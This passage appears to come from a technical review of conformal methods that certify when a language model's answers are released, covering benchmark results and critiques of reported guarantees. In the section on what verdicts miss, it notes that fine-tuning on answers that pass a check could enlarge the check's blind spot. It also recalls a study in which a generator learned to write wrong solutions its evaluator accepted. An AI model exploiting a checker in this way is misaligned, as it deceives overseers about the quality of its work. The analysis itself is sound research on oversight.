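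Past labelled answers can shorten the wait, and Khosravi and Huo use some for this. The drift condition must then also cover the change from the old answers to the new ones.

### Results on benchmark streams

The main experiment used eight benchmarks from medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, with specialised models on most of them. Khosravi and Huo ran ten streams per benchmark at each of six target error rates, 480 streams in all. They counted a violation if the running error rate rose above the target at any point after the first 500 releases, and Conformal Selective Acting had no violations.

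The table shows four of the benchmarks. Each cell gives the share of answers released, then the share of those that were wrong.

| Benchmark and target | Conformal Selective Acting | Adaptive conformal inference | Learn-then-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical exams, 20% | 39% / 11.4% | 75% / 23.2% | 24% / 6.9% |
| MedNLI, clinical notes, 20% | 29% / 6.7% | 97% / 20.3% | 67% / 11.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics, 5% | 72% / 2.6% | 99.7% / 4.8% | 9% / 0.3% |
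| CaseHOLD, legal cases, 25% | 50% / 20.3% | 81% / 28.0% | 15% / 7.8% |

Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the target error rate in all of these streams. On GSM8K its final error rate was below 5%, so the violations came earlier, which a guarantee on the long-run average allows. On MedNLI, Learn-then-Test, which uses a fixed calibration set, met the target while releasing more than twice as many answers as the new method.

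At a strict target of 5%, the limit in the hospital's contract, Conformal Selective Acting released answers on only one of the eight benchmarks, GSM8K.

The streams were also unusually long for the number of questions because each repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order. GSM8K contributed 1,055 questions, and at a 5% target the betting rule needs about 1,800 verdicts even with no errors, so a single pass would probably have produced no releases. The count also leaves out the first 500 releases, where an early cluster of failures would appear.

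### Shifted streams and live training

To simulate shifts, Khosravi and Huo reordered the MedQA and GSM8K questions, such as by putting the easy ones first. Across 16 settings with ten streams each, their method again had no violations, but it released nothing in nine settings. Strict targets probably explain most of those nine, because eight settings used MedQA with a target of 5% or 10%, where the method released nothing even without a shift. Adaptive conformal inference violated the target in 15 settings, and Learn-then-Test did so in four.

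In the live experiments, the team fine-tuned the model after every 100 questions on its own answers that had passed the check. Five combinations of model and benchmark produced 10,300 answers, which the team replayed in shuffled order to make longer streams. Shuffling probably mixed answers from before and after the updates, which would weaken the test of drift.

On four of the five combinations, with targets from 15% to 35%, the method had no violations in 80 streams and released 52% to 91% of answers. The 91% came from a medical benchmark with a 30% target, where the model's overall error rate was already below the target at 28.5%. With a 25% target, the method released no answers on that benchmark.

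The fifth combination used competition mathematics with a 40% target. The method released 53% of answers, and 32% of the released answers were wrong by the end. But in at least one stream, the running error rate reached 57.7% after the first 500 releases. Khosravi and Huo report no violations because, for this benchmark, they counted only crossings of the theorem's wider bound. A 57.7% error rate would breach the hospital's contract. Errors were also more common on the hardest problems, where 49% of released answers were wrong.

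### What the verdict misses

These guarantees limit the rate at which released answers fail the check that supplies the verdicts. Suppose the hospital's rules catch wrong doses but not a certain drug interaction. If 3% of released answers fail the check and 10% of the rest contain the interaction error, the true error rate is 12.7%. Each missed error counts as a correct answer and adds to the evidence for the certificate, so more feedback strengthens the certificate instead of exposing the errors.

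Khosravi and Huo tested verdicts flipped at random up to 20% of the time, and the release error rate stayed below the 30% target. Random flips are a mild test because they make a good threshold look worse than it is, whereas a blind spot makes a bad threshold look good. Fine-tuning on answers that pass could enlarge the blind spot, much as the generator in the meta-evaluation study learned to write wrong solutions that its evaluator accepted. The live experiments couldn't reveal this because they checked answers against an answer key.

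In the hospital example, if a rule-based check takes a fraction of a second, the hospital can run it before release and block every answer that fails. Conformal Selective Acting is useful when the verdict comes too late for that or costs too much to obtain for every answer.

When verdicts take many resources to obtain, one version of the method checks a random fraction of answers and gives each verdict proportionally more weight. In a test on 200 mathematics problems with a 40% target, checking 10% of answers delayed the first certificate from task 70 to task 705. Violations occurred in 6 of 20 runs instead of 1 of 20, although the average final error rate stayed below the target.

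### A sudden change of dataset

Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another. One such transfer was from finding names in news articles to finding them in social media posts. Across 16 combinations of model and transfer, the average loss on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%, against a target of 10%.

A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 cases, and so did an adaptive threshold at each of seven step sizes. Both released almost nothing in the remaining cases. A monitor that received every verdict and released outputs only at certified thresholds had no violations, because it certified no threshold in any of the 16 cases and withheld everything. It released more on easier streams. With a 10% target, for example, it released 65% of one model's data-extraction outputs, without errors.

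The result for adaptive thresholds is doubtful. As printed, Kotte's update lowers the release threshold after an error when it should raise it, and the results suggest that the code did the same. In one case the wrapper released 99% of outputs with an average loss of 53%. With a step size of 0.01 over that dataset's 1,287 texts, an update in the right direction would have kept the loss from releases below about 18% per task.

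A corrected version would probably have missed the target too. The minimum abstention rates in these cases were 33% to 83%, so a wrapper that met the target could release at most 67% of outputs. If the loss from releases settled at 10% per task, the loss per release would be at least 15%.

### Verdicts only on released answers

Users can rate only the answers they receive. Adaptive conformal inference works with such feedback because its update treats every withheld answer alike. Conformal Selective Acting starts by withholding everything, so with only this feedback it would get no ratings and never release anything. If it started from a threshold certified on earlier labels, it could keep using that threshold but could never certify a more permissive one.

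Kotte argues that this kind of feedback rules out any guarantee that the error rate among releases stays within the target at every moment under arbitrary shift. In the proof, an opponent makes the first released answer wrong. But the same opponent would defeat a wrapper with full feedback, because verdicts on earlier answers can't show whether the next one is right. Kotte's guarantee for the monitor avoids this problem by instead bounding the average expected loss of all outputs above a fixed threshold, including those the monitor withheld.

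Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their method, ExAUL, draws a threshold at random for each question and gradually draws those that have done well more often. One rating gives information about many thresholds. If an answer scores 0.8 and the user marks it wrong, every threshold up to 0.8 would have made the same mistake. If the method withholds the answer, every threshold above 0.8 would have withheld it too.

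Lee and colleagues show that after $T$ questions, the number of wrong releases exceeds a fraction $\alpha$ of all releases by at most order $\sqrt{T}$, even if an opponent chooses each question based on everything that happened before. Suppose the method has 100 thresholds and a target of $\alpha = 5\%$, and releases half of its answers. If the constant factor in the learning bound is 1, the excess after 10,000 questions could be about 270, so the guarantee allows a release error rate of about 10%. After a million questions, it allows about 5.5%.
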